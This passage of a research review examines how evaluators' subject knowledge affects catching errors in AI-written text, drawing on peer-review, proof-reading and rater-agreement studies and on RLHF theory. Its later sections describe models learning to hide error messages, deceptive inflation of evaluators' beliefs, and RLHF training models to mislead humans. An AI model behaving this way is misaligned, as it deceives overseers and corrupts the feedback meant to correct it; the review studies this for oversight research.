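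Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested whether experts still miss errors in their own field. They asked graduate students in biology and history to look out for errors while answering questions on both subjects, such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (The forty-niners were looking for gold.) The students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat them later. They still missed some, even when the errors were in bold and underlined, so they can't simply have skipped the words. Cantor and Marsh think people often judge truth by shortcuts instead of retrieving the fact, because the shortcuts usually work.

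Bottoms and colleagues also found that people caught more errors when errors were more common. If that holds for technical text, evaluators will miss a larger share of a model's errors as the model makes fewer of them, because an evaluator who has just approved twenty sound answers has little reason to suspect the next one.

### Planted errors in scientific papers

Peer review is closer to an evaluator's work than answering trick questions is. Reviewers read a long technical text in or near their own field and know they are expected to find faults. Researchers can measure how well they do this by planting errors in a paper and counting how many each reviewer reports.

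In the largest such trial in medicine, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three test papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found on average 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29 and 33 percent. In an earlier test at the same journal, 221 reviewers looked at a paper with eight planted errors. They found a median of two, and 16 percent found none. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) puts the usual share of errors found in controlled trials at between a quarter and a third.

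These figures probably understate what reviewers can notice. A reviewer who has found two fatal flaws can recommend rejection without looking for a third or listing every weakness. But the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors. Biased randomisation, a flaw in how patients are assigned to treatments, can invalidate a trial and was the error reviewers reported most often. More than 60 percent of those who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who did not.

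Schroter and colleagues also randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training, and the training had only a slight effect. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and likewise concluded that training may improve error detection slightly. Reviewers can learn what to look for in a short course, but they can hardly gain the equivalent of years of experience with clinical trials.

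Lack of knowledge is probably not the only reason readers miss errors. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites an editorial that mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95 percent of 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. A reader can often find a discrepancy by comparing two parts of a report, which takes more patience than expertise. These trials show that expertise in the field does not guarantee that a reader will find most of the errors. They can't show how much knowledge, time and effort each contributed, because none of them varied reviewers' knowledge while holding their time and effort fixed.

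### Surface features and underlying principles

Experts know more facts than novices and organise them differently. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced PhD students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to group 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without solving any.

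Both groups made between eight and nine categories on average. The undergraduates grouped problems by surface features, meaning the objects or terms that appear in them, such as "blocks on inclined planes". The PhD students grouped them by the physical law that governs the solution, such as the conservation of energy. The PhD students took 45 seconds per problem and the undergraduates took 30, perhaps because the wording does not show which law applies.

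Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which similar-looking situations called for different laws. One student who had taken a single mechanics course sorted them entirely by appearance. The student labelled two problems "Conservation of Energy" because they were worded in terms of energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. A physics professor sorted all but one of the 20 by the law the researchers had intended.

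An evaluator who made the student's mistake could easily approve a solution that uses the wrong method. For example, when two carts collide and stick together, momentum is conserved but some kinetic energy turns into heat. A model might wrongly assume that kinetic energy stays constant and still make no arithmetic errors, and a novice who sees an "energy problem" would find the method natural. This is an extrapolation, since Chi and colleagues studied how people sort problems, not whether they find errors in solutions.

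Sixteen people are also too few to establish a sharp line between novices and experts. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh gave three introductory classes a similar task that included some of the original problems, and got results that contrast with those of Chi and colleagues. Students who have taken the same course can differ a good deal in what they know, which is a reason to test evaluators on the subject instead of relying on their certificates.

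### Students and mathematicians reading proofs

Proofs are a good test of error detection because a proof can be wrong even when every formula in it is right. Here is an invented example:

> Claim: if n² is even, then n is even. Proof: let n = 2k, where k is a whole number. Then n² = 4k² = 2(2k²), so n² is even.

A proof that n is even whenever n² is even might start by assuming that n is even. The algebra is correct and the claim is true, but the argument proves the converse, that even numbers have even squares. A reader who checks only the equations will accept the proof.

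Selden and Selden asked eight undergraduates to judge four purported proofs in number theory. Inglis and Alcock's *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* reports that the students did no better than chance without help. Their 32 judgements are too few to tell guessing from modest skill, but the paper cites similar results in another branch of mathematics. It also cites studies in which schoolteachers accepted invalid arguments as proofs.

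Students who misjudge proofs still seem to have some idea of what a proof is. In a study by Weber, described by Inglis and Alcock, few successful undergraduates believed that a list of examples could prove a theorem, but many accepted invalid deductive arguments. Selden and Selden observed that students concentrated on algebraic notation and calculations at the expense of the logical structure. In a study by Healy and Hoyles, school students expected algebraic arguments to earn the best marks, even when the algebra was nonsense.

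Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of beginning undergraduates and research mathematicians as they judged purported proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on formulae, while the mathematicians looked back and forth more between consecutive lines, especially where the writer had left the justification for a step implicit, as one of the researchers explains in a post for Oxford University Press (2016).

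Those eye movements make sense given what checking a step involves. Inglis and Alcock divide it into three tasks: noticing that a line needs a justification, working out which justification the writer had in mind, and deciding whether it is valid. Each task takes knowledge that may not be on the page, such as a theorem the writer has not mentioned. Eye movements can't prove that the mathematicians were doing all three, though, and copying the movements would not help a student who doesn't know the theorem.

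Mathematicians do not always agree either. Weber gave the four number-theory proofs to eight of them, who were unanimous on only two. One mathematician disagreed with the rest on the third proof and two did on the fourth, so 29 of the 32 judgements matched the majority's. That is far more consistent than guessing, but the proofs were relatively simple, and a majority of experts can be wrong. Weber also saw mathematicians accept a doubtful step without a full argument, after trying some examples or finding an informal reason to believe it. Like the shortcuts behind the Moses illusion, this saves time and usually works.

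### Do readers know when they are out of their depth?

An evaluator who can't judge an answer does less harm if they recognise this and pass the answer to someone else. Richter and colleagues' preliminary ratings suggest that people have some sense of what they don't know. On statements chosen because people held weak beliefs about them, the 12 students split evenly between "true" and "false", so about half of their verdicts were wrong. Their certainty about these statements averaged about 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 6, slightly above the midpoint, compared with about 5.5 for statements chosen for strong beliefs. The researchers chose the statements partly for these certainty ratings, so the gap may be smaller for an ordinary mix of claims.

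Readers find it harder to judge how well they understand a whole text. Glenberg and Epstein (1987) studied calibration of comprehension, which is how closely readers' confidence matches their performance on questions about a text. Readers with varying amounts of training in physics and music theory read texts on both subjects. They judged their understanding by their general expertise in the field rather than by how well they had understood the particular text.

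If evaluators do the same, a company could reasonably ask people which subjects they know and assign work accordingly, but their confidence within a subject would be a poor guide to which verdicts to recheck. A heart specialist might feel equally sure about an answer on a routine blood-pressure drug and one on a rare clotting disorder, although they prescribe the drug every day and last read about the disorder as a student. Near-experts may be the most prone to this mistake, because their training makes them confident about many topics they have never studied closely.

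### What each kind of error takes to detect

Validation, as Richter and colleagues describe it, does little to catch omissions like the one in the warfarin answer, because a missing sentence cannot contradict anything the reader knows. The best evidence on this comes from AI reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The remaining seven were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and a careful reviewer would have asked whether they had.

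Errors about other texts are also hard to notice, because the reader has to know what those texts say. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted several kinds of error in recent papers. Given detailed instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found about 80 percent of the numerical errors and 76 percent of the mathematical errors in astrophysics papers, but only 18 percent of the cases where a paper misrepresented a work it cited. It found well over half of the misrepresentations in machine-learning papers, and Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that this is because the models know that literature better. The comparison is inexact because they used a different model to plant the errors in each field, but it fits the evidence from human readers that the ability to detect an error depends on knowledge of the particular subject.

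The table applies these findings to five common kinds of error. Its last column is a judgement based on the studies above and on the warfarin example, not the result of a single experiment.

| Kind of error | Example | Knowledge needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | An answer states that ibuprofen has no effect on bleeding | The fact itself, or enough of the subject to doubt the claim and look it up |
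| Invalid step | A proof establishes the converse of the theorem | Rules of logic, and any theorem on which the step silently relies |
| Omission | An answer recommends paracetamol to a warfarin patient without mentioning the risk of prolonged use | What a complete answer would contain |
| Wrong method | A solution assumes constant kinetic energy when two carts collide and stick together | Which principle or procedure fits the problem, whatever the wording suggests |
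| Overclaim | A report concludes from a small trial in healthy young men that a drug is safe for everyone | How much a given kind of evidence can support, and how other patients might differ |

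## How differently do experts and non-experts judge the same AI-written text?

Experts and non-experts often judge the same AI-written text differently, and sometimes their ratings are almost unrelated. That would be expected if detecting errors takes knowledge of the subject. But the groups in these studies usually differ in more than knowledge, and some of the best-known disagreements come from texts that anyone could have checked. The evidence that knowledge itself matters comes from smaller studies, in which specialists notice errors and omissions that other readers miss.

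### Crowdworkers and careful readers

Early results encouraged researchers to replace experts with crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through online marketplaces. In 2008 Snow and colleagues found that the pooled labels of several non-experts could match an expert's on simple language tasks, such as rating the emotion in a headline. Such tasks require little more than knowing the language, so many of the errors are probably occasional slips, which pooling corrects.

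Results were less encouraging for longer texts. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) cites two examples from 2021. Freitag and colleagues found that crowdworkers and professionals ranked machine translation systems differently, and Fabbri and colleagues found almost no correlation between experts' and crowdworkers' ratings of the same summaries. Studies from before 2025 are out of date about AI, because the models that wrote the texts were much weaker than today's, but they still show how much the comparison depends on who the evaluators are and how they work.

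*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) reported one of the widest gaps between experts and non-experts. The researchers showed people a science-fiction story and a summary of it with one clause highlighted, and asked whether the story supported that clause. They had made half of the clauses false, for example by adding a "not" or swapping one character for another. Crowdworkers with a good approval record were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, with a kappa of only 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.71.

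This gap provides almost no evidence about the effect of background knowledge, because the story contained everything the evaluators needed. The freelancers were skilled readers but not subject experts. They also had a reason to be careful, since their test results determined who got a longer job at $15 to $16.50 an hour. Six of the nine who took the test passed.

Krishna and colleagues later asked three of those six, who had experience with biomedical articles, to check summaries of biomedical papers. All three gave the same verdict on 74 percent of clauses, compared with 82 percent for the stories. The subject may have made the work harder even for careful people, although the texts and the systems that summarised them also differed.

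For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) chose 40 general questions because the public could answer them. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of the answer to each question, and Wu and Aji corrected them by hand where necessary. The versions were about 50 or 100 words long, and were either correct or deliberately contained factual errors, misspellings or bad grammar. Wu and Aji had 377 American crowdworkers compare the versions in pairs, and gave 200 of the 5,280 comparisons to 20 people they call experts, who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but not necessarily any training in the subject of the question.

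Wu and Aji used chess's Elo system to turn the choices into ratings. If two versions have ratings A and B, the first should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) of their comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Graduates' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1029 |
| Long, several major errors | 1025 | 892 |
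| Short, several major errors | 937 | 832 |

By this formula, crowdworkers would choose a long answer with major errors over a short correct one about 58 percent of the time, and the graduates would about 31 percent of the time. Asking about accuracy separately didn't help the crowdworkers much. On accuracy alone, they rated short answers with major errors at 955 and short correct ones at 963, so they would pick the correct one 51 percent of the time.

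Lack of knowledge can hardly explain this. One answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Most adults would notice something wrong with that, so many of the crowdworkers probably did not read closely. They had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, while the graduates spent about two minutes on each comparison. The graduates' ratings are rather imprecise, since each version appeared in only about 30 of their comparisons.

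*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) separates care from expertise more clearly. It compares the labels that subject-matter experts, crowdworkers, language models and three attentive non-experts (the paper's own authors) gave to texts. On texts where the language models agreed, the experts agreed with one another 93 percent of the time and the attentive non-experts about as often, but the crowdworkers agreed much less. On texts where the models disagreed, agreement fell to 60 percent among the experts, with a similar drop among the attentive non-experts.

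Careful non-experts were therefore closer to experts than to crowdworkers. However, these non-experts were three researchers working on their own paper, so they were unusually motivated. Labelling a text also depends mainly on what it says, while an evaluator of technical text has to decide whether it is true.

### What specialists notice

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired people with degrees in seven fields, including biology, law and economics, to choose the better of two answers and explain why. They then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 that crowdworkers had written about answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that used web pages to answer questions.

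The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and the crowdworkers in 20. Completeness was the deciding factor in 12 of the experts' explanations and six of the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers more often based their choice on how concise or specific an answer was, which they could judge from the text itself. The most common deciding factor in both groups was how easy the answer was to follow.

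Some of the experts' comments depended on knowledge that the answers did not supply. One expert rejected an answer about blood clots because it wrongly said that blood thinners help break down clots. Another, comparing two explanations of baldness, noted that both left out genetics. A non-expert could have read either pair of answers carefully without finding anything wrong.

High pay does not explain the experts' attention to facts. They earned $3.25 for a question that took 15 to 30 minutes, or between $6.50 and $13 an hour. But the two groups explained choices about different questions and AI systems. The crowdworkers could also skip the explanation, and the experts wrote about three times as much, which gave them more room to mention accuracy. Length matters less for the count of deciding factors, but the difference there, 12 against six out of 50, could easily be chance.

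In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people read the same 30 questions from a public medical forum, each with answers from ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did not know which model had written which answer.

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
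| Completeness (physicians) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Trustworthiness (lay people) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Ease of understanding (lay people) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Actionability (lay people) | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

The lay people trusted the three models almost equally, although the physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness. Afolabi and colleagues also compared the two groups' ratings answer by answer. Lay trust barely correlated with medical accuracy for ChatGPT (r = .03), correlated weakly for Claude (.12), and correlated moderately for Gemini (.47). Trust also correlated with how logically consistent the physicians found the answers for ChatGPT (.50) and Gemini (.45), but only weakly for Claude (.11). Readers can assess logical consistency from the text alone, so it makes sense that lay people would rely on it. But with only 30 answers per model and dozens of correlations,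 a few are likely to look meaningful by chance.

Carelessness doesn't explain the lay ratings well. Afolabi and colleagues calculated how reliable each group's average ratings were, on a scale where 1 means that differences between raters had no effect on the average. The lay people scored 0.50 and the physicians 0.49, so the lay people were judging something fairly consistently, even if it wasn't medical accuracy. Their ratings for actionability, meaning clear steps a patient could take, also put the models in the same order as the physicians did. The highest and lowest models were 0.71 points apart on actionability. In the physicians' ratings, the gap was 0.54 points for accuracy and 1.21 for completeness. Afolabi and colleagues describe the lay ratings as showing "little separation", which is true of trust but not of actionability.

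The main weakness is that the two groups answered different questions. The lay people did not rate accuracy, and some might have been more critical, or admitted that they couldn't tell, if asked about it directly. The sample was also small and young, and the lay participants averaged about 25 years old. Most of the physicians were still in specialist training, in areas such as radiology, dermatology and anaesthetics, so they were only near-experts on many of the forum's questions.

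### Near the field and deep inside it

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing what evaluators knew while keeping the evaluators the same. They paid five people, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, about $31 an hour to judge research reports that AI systems had written in answer to scientific questions.

For the near-expert condition, four evaluators chose existing computer-science questions in or near their own areas. For the deep-expert condition, all five wrote new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. The evaluators read three reports on each question, marked irrelevant passages, rated how well each report covered what they expected, and checked whether the cited sources supported its main claims. Evaluating each set of three reports took about 90 minutes.

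An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same reports for the same qualities. Hwang and colleagues then took the reports two at a time and counted how often the evaluator and the AI judge favoured the same one, or both called a tie.

| Quality judged | AI judge's agreement with near-experts | AI judge's agreement with deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| Relevance of the passages | 43.3% | 54.7% |
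| Coverage of the expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether each citation supports its claim | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Whether each claim has full support | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI judge can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but cannot reproduce a deep expert's assessment. They suggest that deep experts expect more support for a claim because they know the literature better. On relevance, however, the AI judge agreed more with the deep experts. Perhaps near-experts mistook some useful passages for digressions, but the percentages cannot show this.

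The samples are too small to support a firm conclusion. The near-expert figures come from 20 questions and 60 pairs of reports, and the deep-expert figures from 25 questions and 75 pairs. If every pair is treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the eight-point difference in overall agreement runs from about −8 to +24 points. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each question contributed three related pairs. None of the other differences in the table is statistically significant by the same calculation.

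More than the evaluators' knowledge changed in the deep-expert condition. People who write a question know exactly what they wanted from the answer, which is different from knowing the field. Hwang and colleagues also had to replace one of the AI systems, Elicit, in that condition. In a separate analysis, they found that agreement depends heavily on which systems are compared. The AI judge agreed with evaluators on 84 percent of pairs when one system was much better than the other, but on only 43 percent when both were among the best. The deep experts' agreement with the AI judge was lower even though Elicit's reports, which had caused a lot of disagreement, had been removed.

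A follow-up experiment gives better evidence of deference. Hwang and colleagues took the ten questions with the most disagreement from each condition and revisited 151 cases where the evaluator and the AI judge had differed about relevance. Evaluators saw the AI judge's reasons, where it had given any, and could keep their own verdict, switch to the AI's or call the difference subjective. In both conditions, they kept their own verdict in only about 15 to 17 percent of cases. Near-experts switched to the AI's verdict more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective (p = 0.004).

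Some of this switching may have been reasonable. A near-expert who reads a good explanation of why a passage matters should change their mind, and nobody independently established who was right in each case. Deep experts may also have been reluctant to change their verdicts on questions they had written. The p-value overstates the certainty of the result because it assumes the 151 decisions were independent, when they came from at most five people.

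### Which people do AI judges agree with?

Developers usually test an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, so the result depends on which people they choose. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared how experts, lay people and GPT-4 judged the same answers. Ten dietitians judged pairs of answers to 25 questions about diet, and ten clinical psychologists judged pairs of answers to 25 questions about mental health. For each field, ten lay people and GPT-4, now an old model, made the same comparisons.

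The AI judge agreed with the lay people on 80 percent of comparisons in both fields, but with the dietitians on only 64 percent and the psychologists on 60 percent. Dietitians agreed with one another 75 percent of the time, and psychologists 72 percent. The experts' written reasons help explain the difference. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4's explanations often left out dangers like this and tended to favour the more detailed answer.

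The gap between lay people and experts may be less reliable than it looks. The AI judge's overall agreement percentages are all multiples of four, as they would be if each of the 25 questions counted once. In that case, the gap would be four questions in dietetics and five in mental health. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points and lowered its agreement with the lay people by four, which would be one question in each case.

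Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale when they tested 11 language models on 20 existing collections of human judgements. On graded scales, every model's ratings correlated more strongly with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. But the experts and non-experts had mostly judged different things. For example, an expert scored a translation, while non-experts rated whether a reply fitted a telephone conversation. Bavaresco and colleagues offer the speculative explanation that models and non-experts both respond to surface features.

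An AI judge can also agree with experts much more than with non-experts. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* reports that, on the summaries rated by Fabbri and colleagues' experts and crowdworkers, one AI judge's scores correlated 0.55 with the experts' ratings and only 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Making the judge 64 times larger did not close the gap, and a panel of three experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the AI did. The experts' ratings distinguished between the systems that wrote the summaries, but the crowdworkers' ratings depended mainly on which article was summarized, so they contained little information about the quality of the summary.

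These results are compatible if the two groups of non-experts failed in different ways. Judging a summary against its article takes care more than specialist knowledge, so the crowdworkers, whose ratings barely reflected the summaries, may have been careless. Szymanski's lay people may have read attentively but lacked the clinical knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. If so, the AI judge in both studies agreed most with people who judged carefully from the text alone. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

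Newer work shows that AI judges can match experts on some technical material. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), GPT-4o and human experts rated answers to clinical questions using the same instructions. On correctness and relevance, GPT-4o agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another, and sometimes better. The paper does not report the same success in judging whether an answer communicates risks, which is the warfarin answer's most serious failing.

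In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two AI judges rated emotional-support replies on three qualities and agreed with clinically trained raters at kappas of 0.63 to 0.72. The experts agreed with one another at kappas of 0.40 to 0.80. The paper warns that a higher kappa doesn't show that the AI judges did better than the experts. The AI judges were compared with the experts' average rating, which is easier to agree with than any one expert's rating because averaging removes some individual quirks. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) also compares AI judges with a combined verdict, the median of three experts' ratings.

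Agreement among experts can also be a very low standard for an AI judge. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) hired three experts in each of seven fields to choose between answers from GPT-4 and from people on Reddit. Their agreement averaged 0.36 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. It was 0.59 in law but only 0.01 in physics, so an AI judge choosing at random could match the physics experts' agreement with one another.

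An evaluator can agree with experts often and still err in only one direction. In another part of their study, Hwang and colleagues asked 15 researchers in AI and language processing to check 80 claims from AI-written reports against the cited sources. The AI judge and the researchers agreed 69 percent of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85 percent of the disagreements, the AI judge accepted a claim that the researcher found insufficiently supported.

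Hwang and colleagues recommend deep experts for judging qualities that require detailed knowledge, and suggest that near-experts may be better for testing an AI judge meant to simulate general users. Using near-experts is sensible for predicting what users will like, but risky if users also need the report to be correct, because both groups may miss the same faults.

Suppose 70 of 100 research reports are sound, 20 have a fault that any near-expert would notice, and 10 have a fault that only a deep expert would notice. An AI judge, like a near-expert, rejects the 20 and accepts the other 80. It agrees with the near-expert on every report, for a perfect kappa of 1, and with a deep expert on 90, for a kappa of about 0.74, which most researchers would consider good. But it has accepted 10 of the 30 faulty reports, a false acceptance rate of 33 percent. Adding more near-experts to the test would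 not reveal any of those 10.

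## What does missing knowledge do to the feedback that trains a model?

A reward model can learn the mistakes that most of its raters share, just as a majority vote can repeat them. Training can then teach a chatbot to write the kind of answer its raters wrongly accept. The mathematical case for this is strong, but the experimental evidence that it happens in ordinary training is weaker, partly because the best-known experiment had serious flaws.

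### Random error and shared error

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the rewards of two answers, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the difference between the rewards affects this probability. Developers fit the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. If many people rate the same pair and a share p of them choose A, the best-fitting difference is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when the raters split evenly.

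Suppose that answer A is correct and plainly written, while answer B is wrong but sounds assured. Suppose also that experts choose A 90 percent of the time, and that non-experts, who can't see the error, choose A 35 percent of the time. If a fraction e of the raters are experts, the overall share of choices that go to A is p = 0.9e + 0.35(1 − e) = 0.35 + 0.55e. The learned reward favours A only if p is more than half, which requires e to be more than 0.15/0.55, or about 27 percent.

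| Experts among the raters | Share choosing A | Learned r_A − r_B | Learned r_A − r_B if the non-experts chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | −0.62 | 0 |
| 10% | 40.5% | −0.38 | +0.16 |
| 50% | 62.5% | +0.51 | +0.85 |
| 100% | 90% | +2.20 | +2.20 |

Raters who choose at random weaken the experts' signal but can't reverse it, and with enough ratings even a difference of 0.16 becomes clear. Non-experts who share an error reverse the signal, and adding more of them makes the wrong result more certain. The majority in a group of nine such non-experts picks A only 17 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 picks it about once in a thousand times.

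*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the same formula to answer the objection that RLHF's scale is too large for such biases to matter. The paper is about raters in distress, and its numbers are also illustrative, but its argument applies to any systematic bias that raters share.

A real reward model also has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it must generalise from features of the text. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the reward is a weighted sum of these features. If non-experts tend to err by preferring answers with a confident tone, the model can give that tone a positive weight in every subject, including those where the raters made no mistakes. Generalising can also correct raters' errors. A reward model built from a language model has already learned some pharmacology, and if raters prefer the accurate answer on most other pairs,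 it may score A above B despite the labels on this pair.

### From the reward to the trained model

The next stage of training can turn a modest preference into a firm habit. Developers usually reward the chatbot for high-scoring answers and penalise it for drifting too far from the original model. In the formula that Liu and colleagues give, the ideal result produces each answer with a probability proportional to

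(probability under the original model) × e^(reward / τ)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Take the case with 10 percent experts, and suppose the original model gives A and B equally often. If τ is 1, the trained model gives B about 60 percent of the time, which simply reproduces the raters' split. If τ is 0.1, it gives B about 98 percent of the time. A correct majority benefits from the same amplification, so it matters a great deal which side of 50 percent the raters are on.

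Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. This method has the same problem because it is derived from the same two formulas.

### Evaluators who see or understand only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches a model when evaluators can't see everything that matters. In one example, an AI assistant that can suppress error messages installs software, and the evaluator sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention one of the packages, the assistant may have skipped it, or it may have tried to install it, failed and hidden the error. An evaluator who rarely suspects a hidden failure will prefer this log to one that shows the error, so the assistant learns to hide errors.

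In the general model, whatever the AI does has a true value, G. The evaluator sees an observation, forms a belief about what could have produced it, and chooses between options according to their expected value under that belief, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. The developers treat these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so they recover G_obs, the value the evaluator expects from the observation. Training then maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs, when it should maximise J, the average of G.

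Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's error in two. Overestimation, E⁺, is how far G_obs exceeds G, and underestimation, E⁻, is how far it falls short. On average, then:

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), which builds on this work, calls the left-hand side the evaluation error.

The model that looks best to the evaluator may differ from the one that is truly best. If neither is best on both measures, the first has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its evaluation error must be larger, which requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. Lang and colleagues call a higher E⁺ *deceptive inflation*, because the model gains approval by making evaluators overestimate it. They call a lower E⁻ *overjustification*, because the model sacrifices real value to avoid being underestimated. They illustrate overjustification with a PhD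 student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Their main theorem is that at least one of these must occur. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, that developers have unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the best-scoring behaviour. It also assumes a single evaluator with fixed values, so it does not cover a mixture of experts and non-experts. The theorem does not show how large the effect will be.

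Knowing exactly what the evaluator believes would not always solve the problem. If an evaluator can't tell two events apart, their choices show at most an average of how much they value each. Lang and colleagues tried a corrected method in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had failed. The corrected method found the best behaviour in three, but they attribute one of those successes to luck.

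Evaluators of technical text usually see every word but may lack the knowledge to understand it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the theory to this case. It describes a piece of work by its features, such as the correctness of a proof, and distinguishes the degree to which a feature is present from the degree to which the evaluator believes it is. If an evaluator reads an entire proof but can't check it, the proof's true correctness might be 0 while the evaluator believes it is 0.9. Their approval is then good evidence that they value correct proofs, but poor evidence that this proof is correct.

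Lang and Forré propose crediting the approval to what evaluators believed they were approving. In an early experiment, people watching a video thought a robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. Developers who knew about this mistake could reward grasping instead of the pose that looked like grasping. For technical text, developers would need to know which features evaluators care about and how evaluators misjudge those features. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to estimate this, but they have not tested the idea.

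*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a stronger result. If an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that a model can learn, then any model capable enough to do well everywhere will predict the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting the truth. A model can learn an error that non-experts share, such as favouring assured answers, but it can't learn to predict random errors. The theorem concerns an idealised model of unlimited competence, and an actual chatbot may learn the pattern only partly or not at all.

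Evaluators may also understand an answer but fail to foresee its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) addresses this separate problem by collecting feedback after evaluators have seen simulated consequences. A patient who had followed the warfarin answer and started bleeding would rate it very differently.

### Assured wording as a shared cue

The worked example assumed that non-experts lean towards the assured answer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides some evidence that people do. The researchers told language models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in either an authoritative or a cautious tone. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, another rated overall quality and a third rated how assertive each text was. The researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates.

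Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the wording was assertive. They found more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. Ratings of quality and assertiveness correlated at 0.68, but it's unclear from this whether assertiveness raised the quality ratings or good answers simply sounded more assertive.

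In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues tested how much each kind of error lowered an answer's overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. So even raters who notice a false claim may pass little of that information to a reward model through a single score.

The researchers were not experts in the subjects of the texts, and crowdworkers could have found some errors by reading carefully, such as a summary that contradicts its article. The study by Hosking and colleagues is therefore better evidence that raters rely on the same cue than that they lack the same knowledge. Background knowledge may make people rely less on the cue, but this study did not vary how much raters knew.

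The researchers also looked for an effect of assertiveness on training. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways.

### When approval rises and correctness does not

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used RLHF to train small language models on two tasks. In one, the model read a story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without being told which were which.

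For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For code, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

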